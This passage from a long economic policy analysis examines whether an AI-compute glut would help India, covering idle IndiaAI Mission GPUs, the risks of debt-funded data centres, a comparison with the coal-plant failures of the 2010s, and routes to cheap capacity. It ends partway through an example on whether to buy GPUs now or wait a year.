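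The terms also deter people. Singh (2026) interviewed people who use, supply or advise on compute in India for *India's AI compute race*. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, complained about a seven-day limit on leases, which creates a risk for anyone in the middle of adapting a model. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the chips were unsuitable for training the most advanced models and that India had not yet worked out how to run compute reliably. Subbarao also warned that allocating chips first come, first served would favour institutions that already know how to write proposals.

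Meanwhile, other Indian companies can't get enough GPUs. The payments company Juspay told reporters in October that it would have to wait three to six months for more, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Investors and founders described delays of three or four months, which could hold up a whole engineering team. Early-stage startups often have free cloud credits, so in their first year they worry more about access than price.

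Companies are queuing for chips while thousands sit idle, probably in part because some companies aren't eligible to use the idle ones. A recognised startup can't have had a turnover above Rs 100 crore in any year, and Juspay, which swung from a profit of Rs 62 crore to a loss of Rs 90 crore, is probably too big. Others may need particular chips, or want to own them. The idle chips and the queuing companies are in different parts of the market, and a startup can't easily move from one to the other.

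This evidence weakens Rhodium's explanation but doesn't refute it. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Suppliers had asked to sell their spare compute abroad at commercial rates, and the government agreed. They would have had little need to ask if Indian customers had been waiting to pay those rates.

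The Mission has offered a low price to a few hundred approved users, while everyone else has faced a high commercial price. Nobody has tested a low price that any Indian company could get without applying. A glut would create that price, so the Mission's 22% is a reason to doubt Mint's argument but doesn't disprove it.

### What cheaper compute would not fix

India had between 600,000 and 650,000 AI professionals in 2022, and the industry body NASSCOM expected more than 1.25 million by 2027, according to a government reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025). Most Indian companies need people who can adapt an existing model and build it into a product, and India probably has enough such people to use much more compute. Subbarao sees a shortage of researchers who can design new kinds of models or study how models work. Cheap GPUs would let such researchers experiment more, but training more researchers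 takes years.

*Data in Indian languages.* Subbarao said that "50,000 H100s will not save you" if there is too little text and speech to train on. India has 22 constitutionally recognised languages and hundreds of others. The budget for AIKosh, the Mission's data platform, is about Rs 200 crore, less than a twentieth of the budget for compute. AIKosh had 7,541 datasets by February 2026, but had only 26,000 downloads by the end of 2025, according to PIB, the government's press office. Sahdev argues that the Mission has its priorities backwards, because compute gets cheaper without public money and data in Indian languages doesn't. The prospect of a bust strengthens this argument. Cheap compute can help transcribe and translate recordings, but somebody still has to record the speakers.

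The government's draft framework for access to existing data would let developers train models in secure environments with privacy safeguards, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). The government estimates that this could generate $500 billion of value by 2030, which is very optimistic for a framework that was still a draft in late October.

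Cheaper compute creates demand only where cost was the obstacle. A hospital that doesn't trust an AI system, or has no digital records to give it, won't start using one because a GPU-hour costs less. Public services could be large customers, but by August the Mission's challenges and hackathons had led to only 20 AI systems in use in public institutions.

Companies that sell AI also need stable compute prices. Kate pointed out that they often promise customers a fixed price for a long period and can't easily absorb a jump in the cost of compute. It would therefore be risky to price a three-year contract on the temporarily low rents of a glut.

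A lack of electricity doesn't explain the idle chips. Even if all 38,231 of the Mission's GPUs drew as much power as Nvidia's GB300, they would need only about 80 megawatts. Electricity would become a serious constraint if India tried to host hundreds of thousands more GPUs.

India has plenty of cheap solar power but often can't get it to users. Rhodium reports that India wasted 11% of its solar generation in the second quarter of 2026, more than 8,100 gigawatt-hours, because the grid couldn't carry it. That averages about 3.7 gigawatts over the quarter, roughly 46 times what the Mission's chips would need on the assumption above. But the power is available only in daylight and often in the wrong place, while data centres run all night. Industrial customers also pay far more than the power costs to generate, because of transmission charges and surcharges that subsidise other users. Cheap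 chips would solve none of these problems, and would increase demand for power unless Indian companies rented them in data centres abroad.

Having more GPUs would not give India the right to use closed models such as Claude or GPT, because their American developers decide who gets access. Rhodium expects the Indian government to demand reliable access to such models as part of any closer technology partnership with the United States. India has had difficulty building its own frontier models from scratch, which makes Chinese open models attractive as a starting point.

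Cheaper compute would help a good deal here. Juspay's alternative to paying OpenAI or Anthropic for every token is to run open models on GPUs it controls, so its bill doesn't grow with each request. More companies could afford to do the same if GPU rents fell. The open models would still be a few months behind the best closed ones, which matters a lot for difficult programming but much less for answering a farmer's question about crop insurance.

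Cheaper compute would therefore most help companies that already have data, engineers and customers and want to run an open model at a larger scale.

### Why inference matters more than training

Kate estimates that training takes about 80% of the GPU-hours Indians use, but that more than 60% of the startups asking for access want GPUs for inference. The figures differ because the few companies training large models use very many GPU-hours each, while most companies want to run chatbots and other services on existing models. The share that wants inference is growing fast.

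If AI services became popular in India, inference could soon take far more compute than training. As an illustration, if 100 million Indians each asked an AI service ten questions a day, and each answer took one second on one GPU, the answers would take about 278,000 GPU-hours a day. That is 101 million GPU-hours a year, more than five times Sarvam's reported six-month allocation. About 11,600 GPUs running day and night could do the work, but the real number would be higher because people ask more questions during the day than at night.

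Abhishek Singh of the electronics ministry said in March that India could need up to 200,000 GPUs as AI spreads to millions of users (Priyadarshini, 2026, *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh*). His ministry is also asking for public money to build capacity, so the figure is better read as an ambition than as a forecast.

Inference also suits the equipment that a bust would leave. Training a large model needs thousands of similar chips with very fast connections between them, while inference can run on small groups of older chips in different places. Subbarao complains that much of the Mission's hardware is better for inference than for frontier training, but that matters less if most users want inference.

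For simple questions, though, compute is already cheap. At the Mission's H100 price, ten one-second answers a day cost about Rs 8 per person per month if the chips are always busy. Halving the price would save Rs 4, which is unlikely to decide whether a service succeeds, although it adds up to Rs 480 crore a year for 100 million users. Cheaper compute would matter far more for AI agents, which use much more of it per job.

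The Mission's subsidies favour training. They can cover the whole compute bill of a company building a foundation model, but only 40% of the bill for a company running a service for the public. A seven-day lease is also awkward for a service that has to run year-round.

### The mobile-data precedent

The growth of mobile data in India is the best reason to doubt forecasts based on present use. In September 2016 the Jio network launched with months of free calls and data, forcing its rivals to cut prices. Within about three years, the price of a gigabyte had fallen by over 90%, and the average user had gone from less than one gigabyte a month to roughly ten. Anyone measuring demand in 2015 would have concluded that Indians didn't want much mobile data. The price war also drove weaker operators into insolvency, so it partly resembled the hypothetical bust in the column.

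Compute could follow the same path, and Jio is now one of the Mission's suppliers. But phone owners could use cheap data right away, without applying for it, and there were already plenty of videos to watch and people to message. A GPU-hour is useful only to someone who can turn it into a service, so the public would feel the effect of cheap compute later, when companies had built things with it.

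That delay matters because growing demand could absorb a glut of GPUs in less than two years. If Indian companies needed eighteen months to design products, collect data and find customers, they would be ready just as prices started to rise again. Jio's low prices, by contrast, lasted for years, which gave new users and services time to emerge. The mobile-data precedent is a good reason to think Indian demand can grow very fast, but it supports Mint's argument only if much of the preparation is complete before the bust.

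### How to tell whether India is ready

A planner could track three measures. The table's last column is a rough judgment of what each would look like if India were ready for much more compute.

| Measure | Recent figure | Sign of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 22% of committed GPUs in use | About 70% for several months |
| Waiting time | Up to six weeks for a decision on a large request, and three to six months for some commercial buyers | Days, for the chips that users want |
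| Paying users | 237 approved projects | Thousands of users, many renewing without a subsidy |

A second-hand GPU is a bargain only if it is used enough. At 22% utilisation, the one in the earlier example would cost its new owner $3.09 an hour instead of $1.32, more than renting an H100 costs now. The Mission's 22% is a share of chips, not hours, so the share of time in use could be lower.

The government should count only the hours that Indian users run. Otherwise, utilisation could rise because suppliers had found customers abroad, which would benefit the suppliers, without any rise in Indian demand. In the latest bidding round, the government plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs and hand it out as people apply, so the suppliers will have sold all of that time even if nobody uses it. An official gave Rs 57 an hour as an example of the price for one Intel chip. At that price,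 if users took up only a fifth of the time, the government would be paying Rs 285 for each hour of use.

Waiting time helps distinguish weak demand from poor allocation. Idle chips suggest weak demand if there is no queue, but a problem with the rules, the type of chip or the approval process if the queue is long. The government could fix some of those problems without waiting for a bust. IndiaAI would need to publish the time from application to first use for each type of chip, because immediate access to unwanted chips could lower the overall average even if applicants waited six months for B200s.

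*Paying users* are the hardest of the three to inflate. A free or heavily subsidised project shows only that someone was willing to apply for it. A company that finishes its subsidised project and then rents the same chips at full price has found a use worth the cost, and would probably rent more if the price fell.

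## What the same bust would cost India

An AI bust could cost India more than cheap compute would save it. India is building data centres on a large scale for mostly foreign customers, using a lot of Indian debt. Developers haven't started most of the planned sites, so India can still limit its losses on them. It has far less control over a fall in its IT exports, share prices or currency.

### What India is building

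The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can supply to computers. India's capacity was 1.57 gigawatts in August 2026, up from about 375 megawatts in 2020, according to an official factsheet cited in IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). The Indian rating agency Crisil expects it to grow fivefold to about 7.5 gigawatts by March 2030. That would take more than Rs 3 trillion (about $31 billion) of investment over four financial years, according to Business Standard's *India's data centre capacity expected to increase five-fold by 2030* (2026).

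Other forecasts of India's data centre capacity in 2030 range from 3 to 12 gigawatts. The investment bank Axis Capital forecasts 3 gigawatts because backup generators are sold out two years ahead and power approvals take about 18 months, according to ANI's *India Data Centre Capacity May Cap at 3 GW by 2030* (2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts 12 gigawatts, more than half of it for AI, according to IANS's *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026).

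Most of India's planned data centre capacity is not yet under construction. In June the property consultancy Knight Frank counted 0.32 gigawatts under construction, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre pipeline reaches 8.33 GW driven by AI adoption* (2026). Developers had committed to another 2.92 gigawatts, and 5.41 gigawatts were at an early stage.

Google has one of the largest plans, intending to spend $15 billion in Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh. Gautam Adani plans to invest $100 billion in data centres by 2035, and Mukesh Ambani's group plans to invest up to $110 billion in AI infrastructure over seven years, according to Business Standard's *New-age industries fuel corporate capex cycle* (2026). Rhodium Group counts more than $300 billion of commitments in the past year, about ten times Crisil's investment figure.

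The cost of chips probably explains part of that difference. The property firm JLL estimates that India needs about $110 billion to expand its data centre capacity from 1.6 to 6 gigawatts by 2029, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026). That is $25 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $5 billion in Crisil's forecast. The gap suggests Crisil leaves out the computing equipment tenants bring. Some announced projects also run well beyond 2030, and some may never happen.

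A 20-year tax holiday helps to attract the builders by exempting foreign cloud companies from tax until 2047 if they use Indian-owned data centres for their global operations. States add concessions on land, power and duties. In a bust, the tax holiday would cost the central government little, because a company with no profit would have owed little tax anyway. The states are more exposed. *India's Data Center Boom Should Learn from its Dams* (Saklani and Kapoor, 2026) describes how they compete for projects with subsidised land and promises of more electricity. A state may have to provide both before a data centre earns anything.

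### Indian debt and foreign demand

In The Core's *India’s Data Centre Demand Curve is in California. The Debt Lives Here* (2026), Dev Chandrasekhar argues that India has taken the riskier side of the AI boom. Indian developers typically borrow three or four rupees for every rupee of their own. The lenders include State Bank of India (SBI), the large private banks, and PFC and REC, two state-controlled companies that traditionally finance electricity, while foreign investors mostly buy shares. The developers' demand forecasts come from American cloud companies, and in most cases nobody has signed a lease for the new AI capacity.

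A foreign shareholder can lose everything without hurting an Indian bank, but a bad local loan hurts the bank directly. Chandrasekhar contrasts this with Meta's Hyperion project, whose bondholders are specialist investors paid extra interest for the risk.

Crisil's figures suggest that the immediate danger is much smaller. Existing Indian data centres are about 90% utilised, and customers have contracted for more than 95% of the capacity under construction. These percentages measure rented space, so they can be right even though GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission are idle. If the 95% applied to the 0.32 gigawatts that Knight Frank lists as under construction, at most about 16 megawatts would lack a customer. The two firms count differently, but the amount is clearly small.

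Later projects are less certain of tenants. Customers have contracted for nearly half of the roughly 6 gigawatts that Crisil expects, which leaves more than 3 gigawatts without a tenant. Makhana Mornings' *The power and customer risks behind India’s data-centre forecast* (2026) points out that Crisil's forecast covers only companies that rent space to others. The forecast is therefore of little use for judging campuses that conglomerates build for their own AI businesses. Chandrasekhar's warning thus applies mainly to projects that lenders may finance over the next few years. Chandrasekhar also accepts that much of the pipeline is ordinary data-centre space with paying tenants.

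Some of the debt also comes from abroad. S&P Global found in September that foreign funds are moving towards lending and minority stakes, according to The New Indian Express' *Data centres in India see shift in foreign investment to debt* (2026). The established operators, which have about 75% of the industry's capacity, built it with a good deal of shareholders' money, according to Infrastructure Today's *Data Centres Set to Ride Next Digital Wave*.

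In late 2025 Crisil expected Indian data centre operators' debt to stay at 4.6 to 4.7 times their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, according to IANS's *India's data centre operators’ revenue to surge 20-22 pc annually by FY28*. At an assumed interest rate of 9%, interest would take about 42% of those earnings (4.65 × 9%). Earnings could fall by more than half and still cover the interest, though not the loan repayments. A newcomer whose only building is empty would have no earnings to cover either.

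### How much Indian lenders could lose

Public figures on lenders' exposure are incomplete. Nabfid, a state-run infrastructure lender, has approved loans of more than Rs 3,000 crore each to at least four data centres, or over Rs 12,000 crore in all, according to Business Standard's *Nabfid sanctions over ₹3,000 crore loans for data centres amid AI push* (2026). Borrowers can wait up to five years to start repaying, and then have ten years to finish. The delay suits a slow construction project, but it also means a loan could look healthy until 2031 even if the expected tenant pulled out in 2028.

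A planner can still estimate the possible loss. Suppose developers borrow 75% of Crisil's Rs 3 trillion, or Rs 2.25 trillion, all from Indian lenders. If half of those loans failed and lenders recovered half of what they were owed on the failed loans, they would lose about Rs 560 billion.

SBI alone had assets of Rs 76.6 trillion in June, so a loss of this size, spread across many lenders, would be unlikely to bring down the banking system. It would hurt specialist lenders such as Nabfid, PFC and REC much more if their share was large. The loss would also be about 25 times what the IndiaAI Mission would save if everything in its Rs 4,568 crore compute budget cost half as much. Private companies would save on compute too, but their savings would have to be very large to make up the difference.

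Overall bank lending in India was 19.1% higher at the end of September than a year before, according to *The Risk in India's Credit Boom Lies in What It Funds* (Vasudevan, 2026). That growth is above the 30-year average of 16.9% but well below the peaks of 36% in the 2004–07 credit boom and 24% in the 2010–13 boom. Vasudevan is concerned about what the loans pay for, not how fast they are growing.

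### If a tenant withdraws

Suppose a developer puts Rs 250 crore into a data centre and borrows the other Rs 750 crore. The American cloud company that was expected to rent it postpones its Indian expansion, and the site eventually sells for Rs 400 crore.

| Who loses | What they lose | What could reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its Rs 250 crore | Another tenant |
| Banks | Rs 350 crore of their Rs 750 crore loan | A guarantee from the developer's parent company |
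| Power utility | Money spent on lines and reserved electricity | Other customers who need the power |
| State government | The value of cheap land and waived duties, and perhaps the cost of rescuing the utility | The right to take the land back |

The developer is in a stronger position if the tenant has signed. Contracts now run for 15 to 20 years, up from 10 to 12, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026). Crisil adds that few have yet come up for renewal. Contract length also matters less than who signed and when they can leave. A 15-year lease with Microsoft is a much better asset than one with an AI startup that depends on its next funding round.

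The damage would also depend on who owns the chips. A landlord that rents out only space and power leaves the risk of obsolescence to the tenant. A company that borrows to buy GPUs and rents them out has to repay the loan with income from short-lived equipment. Chandrasekhar expects these GPU-rental companies to default first, and thinks the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised rates add to their risk by capping what they can charge. The cap probably has little effect so far, because only a few hundred projects can get those rates, and a worldwide fall in GPU rents would be a far bigger threat.

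Construction loans from 2024 and 2025 come up for refinancing from 2028–29, when lenders will want to see tenants. Developers can reduce the risk by building in stages. Land and buildings make up 25–30% of the cost, and operators usually put these in place before they have customers, as Crisil told ThePrint in 2024. If a developer waits for a tenant before buying the cooling and power equipment, and none appears, at least 70% of the money is still unspent.

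*Power* is harder to add in stages. Crisil expects data-centre capacity by the 2030 financial year to equal about 80% of today's peak electricity demand in Visakhapatnam, 60% in Mumbai and 20% in Hyderabad. Distributors in India usually pay power plants a fixed charge for being available, whether or not they take the electricity. If a distributor reserved one gigawatt, available 85% of the time, at a fixed charge of Rs 2 per unit, it would owe about Rs 1,490 crore a year. Without the data centres, its other customers would have to cover that through higher bills, or the state would. A growing city could use the spare power eventually, but Visakhapatnam would take much longer than Hyderabad.

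State governments could also spread the damage. Rhodium Group thinks they are the most likely to go back on their terms, because they justified the concessions by promising jobs that data centres can't deliver, and their finances are already strained. Empty data centres would add to the pressure on them to do so. If a state withdrew cheap power or land from every operator, it would also hurt those with paying tenants.

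### The coal plants of the 2010s

India has overbuilt with borrowed money before. In the 2000s and early 2010s, private companies built coal-fired power plants because they expected electricity demand to keep growing fast. Many plants lacked a secure coal supply or a long-term buyer for their power, and the state distributors that should have bought it were often deep in debt.

In March 2018 the energy committee of India's parliament listed 34 coal plants in financial trouble. They had about 40 gigawatts of capacity, more than a third of it unfinished, and owed lenders about Rs 1.74 trillion. Around 11% of all Indian bank loans were bad that month, because of trouble in steel, roads and other industries as well as power. The banks spent years recovering and lent less to everyone in the meantime.

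What lenders got back depended heavily on when they sold:

| Plant | Running capacity | Buyer | Approximate price | Price per running megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMR Chhattisgarh | 1,370 MW | Adani Power, 2019 | Rs 3,530 crore | Rs 2.6 crore |
| Lanco Amarkantak | 600 MW | Adani Power, 2024 | Rs 4,100 crore | Rs 6.8 crore |
| KSK Mahanadi | 1,800 MW | JSW Energy, 2025 | Rs 16,000 crore | Rs 8.9 crore |

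The last two prices also cover large half-built extensions, so prices rose less than the table suggests. Lenders still recovered only about a quarter of what they were owed from the Lanco sale. But by the mid-2020s India needed more electricity, and working coal plants were valuable again. Adani bought cheaply in 2019 from lenders who sold before that happened.

This was a productive bubble of a sort, since Indians now use the electricity, but Indian investors and banks bore most of the losses. If an Indian company buys a failed Indian data centre for 40% of its cost, another Indian company or a bank loses the other 60%, so the country as a whole has not saved it.

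Data-centre debt of Rs 2.25 trillion would exceed the coal plants' debt in 2018, but Indian banks now lend more than twice as much as they did then. Data centres under construction also have contracts that many of the coal plants lacked. Lenders to a GPU company would be in the worst position, because they would have almost nothing left to sell after six years. Lenders to a coal plant could wait that long for a better price, and lenders to a building with a good grid connection could perhaps do the same.

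### IT services

India's biggest exposure to an American AI bust may be its IT companies rather than its data centres. They sell software work and support to businesses abroad, and many of those customers are American and would cut their budgets in a recession. Growth in India's services exports rose from 7.6% a year in the five years before the pandemic to 14% between the 2023 and 2025 financial years, according to finance ministry figures in KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026).

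India exported roughly $390 billion of services in the year to March 2025. If a bust cut growth from 14% to 4% for one year, exports would be about $39 billion lower than otherwise, which is more than the data-centre investment Crisil expects over four years. The net loss would be smaller, because the workers could do other things and services include much besides IT. Even so, a moderate slowdown in exports could easily outweigh the failures of individual data centres.

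The bust could bring Indian IT companies some new work too. They already deploy AI for businesses abroad, and Rhodium reports that they have partnerships with the big American technology firms. If compute became cheap, more foreign businesses could afford to use AI and would need someone to install it. But the Indian companies would probably lose orders before this new work arrived. After the dot-com crash, India's software exports kept rising, but much more slowly.

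A fall in share prices alone would do less harm to these companies than a recession. Their customers are mainly banks, retailers and manufacturers, most of which could continue their IT projects even if Nvidia's shares halved.

### Would investors move their money to India?

Some investors expect India to gain from an AI bust because few AI companies are listed there. They think money that had gone into technology shares in the United States and South Korea would move to India, a view The Week described in November 2025. In August, Raychaudhuri (2026) wrote in *Is India Asia's ultimate 'anti-AI' trade?* that India, a supposed "AI loser", was emerging as a haven as Asia's AI-driven share boom cooled.

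Sanjay Malhotra, the governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), similarly said in October that a correction in AI shares in rich countries might bring more capital to India (Dey, 2026, *AI investment boom supports markets, but slowdown could trigger sharp repricing*). But he also listed high AI valuations among five major risks to the global financial system, along with private credit and borrowing by non-bank lenders.

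An AI bust could bring foreign money into India or drive it out, depending on the kind of bust. If investors lose faith only in AI, they will want to own something different, and Indian banks and consumer companies are an obvious choice. If a credit crisis spreads, funds will have to raise cash by selling whatever they can. In 2008 Indian banks held few of the American mortgage securities that caused the crisis, yet foreign investors pulled out, Indian share prices fell by more than half, and the rupee went from about 39 to about 50 to the dollar.

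India would also lose some foreign direct investment if cloud companies postponed their data centres. In *Indian financial markets*, a speech from the spring of 2026, Malhotra expected this investment to stay robust, partly because of new projects in finance and technology. The effect on the rupee would be smaller than the announced amounts suggest, because much of the money would have left the country again to pay for imported chips.

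The rupee was already weak before the November sell-off. After it hit record lows, the RBI opened a special window for Indians abroad to deposit foreign currency in Indian banks, which brought in $127 billion. India also has substantial reserves, which Malhotra said in the spring covered 11 months of imports. But banks must repay the deposits, normally within five years, so many repayments may fall due around the time data-centre developers are looking for new loans.

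A weaker rupee would also reduce the gain described in the Mint column. If GPU rents fell by 30% in dollars while the dollar became 10% more expensive in rupees, an Indian customer would save 23% (1 − 0.7 × 1.1). IT exporters would benefit from the weaker rupee because they earn dollars and pay salaries in rupees, but borrowers with dollar debts and rupee income would owe more in rupees.

### The losses India can still limit

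India can't stop American companies from cutting their IT budgets or foreign funds from selling shares, though the RBI can use its reserves to slow a fall in the rupee. India would bear these costs even if it had never built a data centre.

India has much more control over what it lends, builds and gives away:

| Avoidable loss | How to limit it |
|---|---|
| Loans to data centres without tenants | Pay out most of the loan only after a creditworthy tenant signs |
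| Long loans for chips | Require repayment within about four years |
| Unused power lines and reserved electricity | Charge the developer a deposit and a minimum monthly bill |
| Wasted state concessions | Grant them in stages as the data centre opens |
| Dollar debt on rupee income | Require borrowers to insure against a fall in the rupee |

In the earlier example, the distributor owed Rs 1,490 crore a year for electricity it had reserved. If its contracts had set a minimum bill, requiring developers to pay for 80% of that even when their sites were empty, its other customers would have to cover only about Rs 300 crore. The promise would be worth little if a developer went bankrupt, so the distributor would also need a deposit.

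Competition between states makes such terms hard to enforce. A developer that dislikes a deposit in Maharashtra can seek better terms in Andhra Pradesh. According to Deccan Chronicle's *What India Can Learn from the US About Data Centres* (2026), India has no single national framework for data centres' effects on power, water and the grid, so nothing stops the states from outbidding one another. A national minimum for deposits and power charges would help more than caution by any one state.

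Caution also has drawbacks if the boom continues. A bank that insists on a signed lease will lose business to one that doesn't, and India may get fewer data centres. But a project that starts a year late can still earn money, while one that opens during a glut may never repay its loans. The columnist Devangshu Datta suggests, rather cynically, in Business Standard's *Of bots, watts, and water* (2026) that protests which slow down data centres might help India if the bubble bursts. Shortages of generators and grid connections could have the same effect.

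## How India could plan to obtain cheap capacity

If a bust makes compute cheap, India could benefit most quickly by renting it abroad, a few months at a time. Indian buyers could also take over failed data centres at home or import used servers, and India could attract projects that developers had planned for other countries. All of these options would take longer, and GPUs age in the meantime.

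The Mint column argues only that India should plan, so planners have to work out the methods. Mittal has one method in mind, diverting projects from the United States. Business Standard's November 10 editorial, *Checks and balances* (2026), instead urges India to prepare for volatile financial markets in case investors abandon AI.

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Route | Speed | Cost | Control | Likeliest failure |
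|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | Days to weeks | No purchase, but rent in dollars | Low | Rents recover, or access ends |
| Buying failed Indian data centres | One to three years | Low price, then years of running costs | High | The court case outlasts the chips |
| Importing used servers | Three to nine months | Cheap chips, plus testing and housing | High | Permits take too long, or the machines don't fit the building |
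| Attracting diverted projects | Two to four years | Concessions on tax, land and power | Low, unless India reserves a share | The projects go elsewhere |

### Renting abroad

An Indian company can rent GPUs in Louisiana or Norway without needing an import permit, building or grid connection in India. If the foreign owner overpaid for the chips, foreign shareholders and lenders bear that loss. At $1.20 per GPU-hour, the price in the earlier example of a bust, Rs 100 crore would rent about 1,000 H100s for a year.

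Distance is a minor problem for most uses. Light takes about 70 milliseconds to cross 14,000 km of fibre, roughly the distance from Louisiana to Mumbai, so a round trip takes at least 140 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot would hardly notice the delay, though it would make a live voice service feel slower.

US export controls mainly restrict where companies can ship chips, and have largely not covered renting chips over a network. Rhodium Group expects Chinese developers to use this gap. If Washington closed it, Indian customers might face new checks too. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer.

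Indian rules are a more immediate limit on using capacity abroad. The Reserve Bank requires companies to store payment data only in India, and government bodies generally have to use approved clouds that keep their data in the country. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 also lets the government block transfers of personal data to countries it names. A company could still train a model abroad on public text, or test one on artificial data. But if India tightens these rules to raise demand for its own data centres, it will also close off foreign capacity, the quickest source of cheap compute.

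The provider may go bankrupt. An American company in bankruptcy can stop honouring its contracts if the court approves, and a customer who has paid a year in advance then has to claim the money back as an unsecured creditor. Indian renters should therefore pay monthly and keep copies of their data and models elsewhere.

### Buying through insolvency

An AI glut could also bankrupt data centres in India. IMA India, a business advisory group, warns that falling compute prices would make it harder for heavily indebted developers to refinance.

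Under India's Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code of 2016, a lender can take a company to a tribunal once the company has defaulted on at least Rs 1 crore. If the tribunal accepts the case, it freezes other claims and appoints a professional to run the business. Buyers then submit rescue plans, and a plan needs approval from lenders with 66% of the votes. Secured lenders get most of the money, and shareholders usually get nothing. An approved plan generally frees the new owner from old debts that the plan doesn't cover.

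The legal deadline for this process is 330 days, and many cases run well past it. Even a 330-day case would use up 45% of the remaining life of a GPU with two years left. A buyer would therefore want the professional to keep the chips running and rented out during the case, and someone would have to keep paying for electricity and repairs. The building and its grid connection can survive a long case much better.

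Buyers also have to find out what the bankrupt company owns. If it rents out space and power, the servers usually belong to its tenants, who can take them away. If it leased its GPUs, they belong to the leasing company. Buyers would gain the most from companies that own both the building and the chips. Rising Kashmir reports that Yotta, one of the IndiaAI Mission's suppliers, has invested more than $1.5 billion in infrastructure and committed another $2 billion to chips, funding some of it with conventional debt. These figures show how much equipment a single Indian owner can have, though they are not a sign that Yotta is in distress.

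Government permissions may be harder to transfer to a buyer than equipment. Aircel, a mobile operator, paid about Rs 6,000 crore for 20-year rights to use radio spectrum, and State Bank of India and other banks accepted those rights as security for loans in 2014. When Aircel ran out of money, the telecoms department demanded about Rs 10,000 crore. Zerodha's *SBI fights the court on what a telecom loan means* explains why the resulting dispute matters to banks that lend to any business built on a government-granted right. A data centre depends less on such rights than a phone company does, but its value may still rest on cheap state land, a tax exemption or a reserved power supply. A buyer should therefore get written agreement from the state and the power distributor before bidding.

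Since Indian banks would bear much of the loss, this route would save the country less than it saves the buyer. The government owns most of State Bank of India, for example, so if it bought a data centre from the bank's borrowers at a very low price, taxpayers would gain as buyers but lose as the bank's owners. The better reason to buy is to keep a useful site running that would otherwise stand empty.

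### Importing used servers

By importing servers, India could buy equipment on which foreign lenders take the loss and keep it under Indian control. Importing would also involve the most paperwork per machine.

An American chip stays subject to US export law when its owner resells it, even from a third country. The controls that applied in 2023 were aimed mainly at China, and most Indian buyers didn't need a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited most countries, including India, to about 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027 without special approval. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. For comparison, the IndiaAI Mission's shared pool alone passed 45,000 GPUs of various kinds by June 2026, according to EconoTimes.

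Such a limit could return. *The AI Investment Cycle* notes that India is not a US treaty ally with full access to the most advanced chips. If Indian owners rented their spare GPUs to Chinese developers now, they would give Washington a reason to restrict sales to India. That could later prevent other Indian companies from buying cheap American chips in a bust.

India's 2023 Foreign Trade Policy restricts imports of second-hand electronics covered by the country's compulsory safety-registration scheme. Importers need an authorisation and have to meet the scheme's conditions. That year the government introduced a separate authorisation system for imports of servers and laptops, including new ones. Large purchases are still possible under both rules, but approvals take time. If a GPU has two years of useful life left, each month of waiting for a permit uses up about 4% of that life.

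Under the E-Waste (Management) Rules of 2022, importers of used equipment are responsible for recycling all of it at the end of its life, unless they re-export it. Recycling costs little compared with the price of a GPU, but a buyer of very old chips would soon have to arrange it. Machines that don't work are a bigger problem. Since January 2025, the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous waste, has required the importing country's consent for shipments of all electronic waste. The United States has not joined the treaty, so an Indian importer generally can't accept American machines that count as waste. The importer should have every server tested and documented as working before it leaves the seller's site.

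An Indian data centre built for ordinary racks can run older eight-GPU servers if it adds some power and cooling, but it cannot run the newest racks. A sensible importer would start with the available building and look only for servers it can support.

### Attracting diverted projects

Mittal told NDTV that the investment surge could face a shakeout but that "Superintelligence is here to stay", according to EconoTimes. Business Standard's *From bicycle parts to satellites* (2026) reports that he plans to expand Airtel, Bharti's telecoms company, into AI and cloud services, so he has a stake in American projects moving to India. EconoTimes also says that his view is a forecast, and that the figures show planned growth in India, not a shift of investment from the United States.

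Whether Mittal is right depends on why American spending slows. If cloud companies have money and customers but can't get permission to build, they will look for other sites. If they run out of money or customers, they will cancel projects in Visakhapatnam as well as in Virginia. His prediction is therefore much more plausible if politics limits building than if the slowdown comes from the bust described in the Mint column.

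There is some evidence of such a limit. Open's *Fine Print of a Boom* reports that New York became the first US state to impose a one-year moratorium on hyperscale AI data centres. But developers can go to another state before they go to another country. The Nasdaq rose 1.1% the day after the November 5 fall. By then, according to Kaul (2026) in *AI, Oil and Why Dalal Street Has Little Reason to Relax*, investors were hearing that new data centres could move to friendlier states, though Kaul expects that to take time.

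India also has foreign rivals. SoftBank has committed to develop and operate 5 gigawatts of AI data centres in France, more than three times India's total capacity in August, at a cost of up to €75 billion. Compute Forecast's *America’s Political AI Backlash Is India’s Opportunity, But Not a Guarantee* argues that India could attract displaced investment but would have to make strategic commitments to get lasting benefits.

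According to Rhodium, Mumbai is the second-cheapest major data-centre hub in the world to build in, after Shanghai, but a typical Indian project can need 30 to 40 separate approvals, which is the country's main handicap. A state could prepare a few sites in advance, with clear land titles, environmental permits and a firm date for the grid connection. That would save a developer more time than another tax break, and the sites would still have some value if no developer came.

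A foreign data centre in India doesn't automatically give Indians cheap compute, because its owner can sell all of it to customers abroad. The state could make part of its concessions conditional on the owner offering Indian users a share at the market price. By SemiAnalysis's figures, 5% of a one-gigawatt campus could power about 24,000 GB300s, which is more than half as many GPUs as the Mission has now. Developers would dislike the condition, and a rival state might drop it. But guaranteeing Indian users the chance to rent at the market price would cost the owner much less than subsidising them, especially in a glut.

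### Buy now or wait a year?

Waiting a year makes sense if the expected fall in price is worth more than the use the buyer gives up. In an illustrative example, a government agency plans to spend Rs 1,000 crore on GPUs. It expects them to be 20% cheaper in a year anyway, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a glut that would take another 40 percentage points off the price:

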